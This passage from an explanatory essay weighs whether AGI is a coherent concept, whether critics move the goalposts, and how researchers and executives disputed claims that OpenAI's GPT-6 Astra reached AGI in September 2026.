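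The remaining two objections are to the concept of AGI. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that the term has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit the people selling the technology. They mention a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profit. They also think promises of AGI help executives attract public money, avoid accountability and weaken regulation.

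Those interests are a good reason to check a company's claims carefully, but they don't show that the claims are false. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suspected critics of wanting to preserve something special about humans or of worrying about jobs. We can't judge what a model can do from either side's motives. The complaint about vagueness is more serious, because no score can show that a system has reached an undefined goal. A specific checklist, such as that of Hendrycks and colleagues, avoids this problem but requires choices about what to include.

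The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further, saying in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that different problems need different abilities, some of which conflict. Young children learn quickly because their minds are flexible, but the same flexibility makes them bad at long-term planning. If Gopnik is right, no test could find general intelligence in a machine, because it doesn't exist. We could still ask whether one machine can do as wide a range of things as one person, which is most of what employers and many researchers want to know. Chen and colleagues set aside views like hers and assume that humans have general intelligence.

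### Moving the goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse doubters of moving the goalposts. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* notes that GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test, the best-known test of machine intelligence for 75 years, barely made the news. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people dismiss a skill as merely mechanical once a machine acquires it, to preserve the idea that humans are special.

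Critics are sometimes fairly accused of changing their standard for intelligence after a machine meets it. Suppose a critic promises to call a machine intelligent if it passes a certain exam, then demands a Nobel Prize after it passes. If the critic can't identify anything wrong with the exam, the new demand is an evasion. Almost no human could meet it, although the critic presumably thinks humans are intelligent.

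Revising a test is reasonable when the critic can point to a defect that doesn't depend on who passed. Chess turned out to have such a defect, because a machine that could do nothing else won. Critics had also identified weaknesses in the Turing test long before GPT-4.5 passed it in 2025. Block published his objection in 1981, and in 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced a third of its judges that it was human by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its odd English and gaps in knowledge. Critics who rejected the test in the 1980s are therefore not moving the goalposts, but those who accepted it until GPT-4.5 passed need to explain why they changed their minds.

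A fair replacement test should still measure the original concept, and ordinary people should be able to pass it. A test of whether a system remembers last week's conversation meets both conditions. It helps if critics announce their standards in advance, as ARC Prize did when it launched ARC-AGI-3 and warned that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Even readers who disagree with that warning can't fairly call it an excuse made up after GPT-6 Astra's success.

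Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering the standard for general intelligence by replacing the original idea of flexible, robust competence in new situations with good performance on known tests. The 2023 podcast *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* had already called the essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig "a maze of hype and moving goalposts". But the original standard is also in dispute. Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, whereas the term's early users were concerned with breadth.

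### The claims of September 2026

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, closed with the line "Welcome to the AGI era", but his other public remarks were less definite. Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun. He expected people to look back on roughly this time, and perhaps this model, as the moment AGI was created.

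Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote more bluntly, "AGI has arrived." The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the reply in *Nature*, answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). Fortune (2026) reported that Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, since OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips.

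Huang had said earlier in the year that AGI already existed. According to R&D World, his standard then was an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. If AGI already existed by that standard, it could not have arrived with Astra, so in September he must have been using a different standard or no standard at all.

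OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). OpenAI had done much to popularise the term. Declaring AGI also had legal consequences, because OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in October 2025 that some of Microsoft's rights would last until OpenAI reached AGI, and that independent experts would have to verify any announcement that it had.

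Information Age asked two Australian researchers for their views. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He was confident that someone would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" at which it failed. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected mainly to the concept of AGI. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what, and with which tools. In her view, public evidence couldn't establish that Astra was AGI because the term had no stable definition.

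In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) agreed that Astra looked like a genuine advance. He was especially pleased that it built explicit symbolic models of the games it played, since he had long argued that AI needed such models. But he thought it was unknown how robust this ability was, and he expected many problems on open-ended real-world tasks. He also wanted to see Astra attempt the ten tasks in his 2024 bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. The tasks range from learning almost any new video game within hours to writing Pulitzer-quality books and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

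Forrester, a consultancy, accused Marcus of using these tasks to move the goalposts towards superintelligence. He had set them almost two years earlier, so he did not invent them to exclude Astra. But Marcus also helped to write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, which takes a well-educated adult as its standard, and very few educated adults could win a Pulitzer. The hardest tasks are therefore unreasonable requirements for AGI under that definition, although they are reasonable subjects for a bet about how far AI will go.

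Much of this disagreement was about definitions. Hardly anyone disputed what Astra had done in its tests, and Brockman, Altman and Rebecca Johnson all considered the term "AGI" unclear. Forrester reported that Astra lost what it had learned when a session ended, and that it could not adapt to a user's preferences over months. Forrester still called Astra AGI, though "barely competent", because its definition, published a year earlier, allowed for a first stage with such limits. Someone who thinks general intelligence requires lasting learning would take the same facts as proof that Astra fell short.

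The disagreement was also about facts, as Marcus identified when he asked how robust Astra's abilities were. He expected it to do best where a computer can check the results. METR found in November that recent models were still much weaker at tasks requiring judgement, which fits that expectation. Ben Goertzel, the AGI pioneer, told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could have done himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. That is one user's impression, but researchers could test it by asking experts to blindly rate original work by people and by models.

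Walsh's prediction is even easier to check. Researchers could agree on a list of tasks that most eight-year-olds can do, including some that depend on remembering last week, and give them to children and to the newest model. Failures by the model would confirm his prediction. They would also be strong evidence that the model is not AGI for anyone who, like Walsh, expects AGI to match all human abilities. Chen and colleagues could accept a few such failures, because their definition requires AGI to do almost everything people can do, but not all of it.
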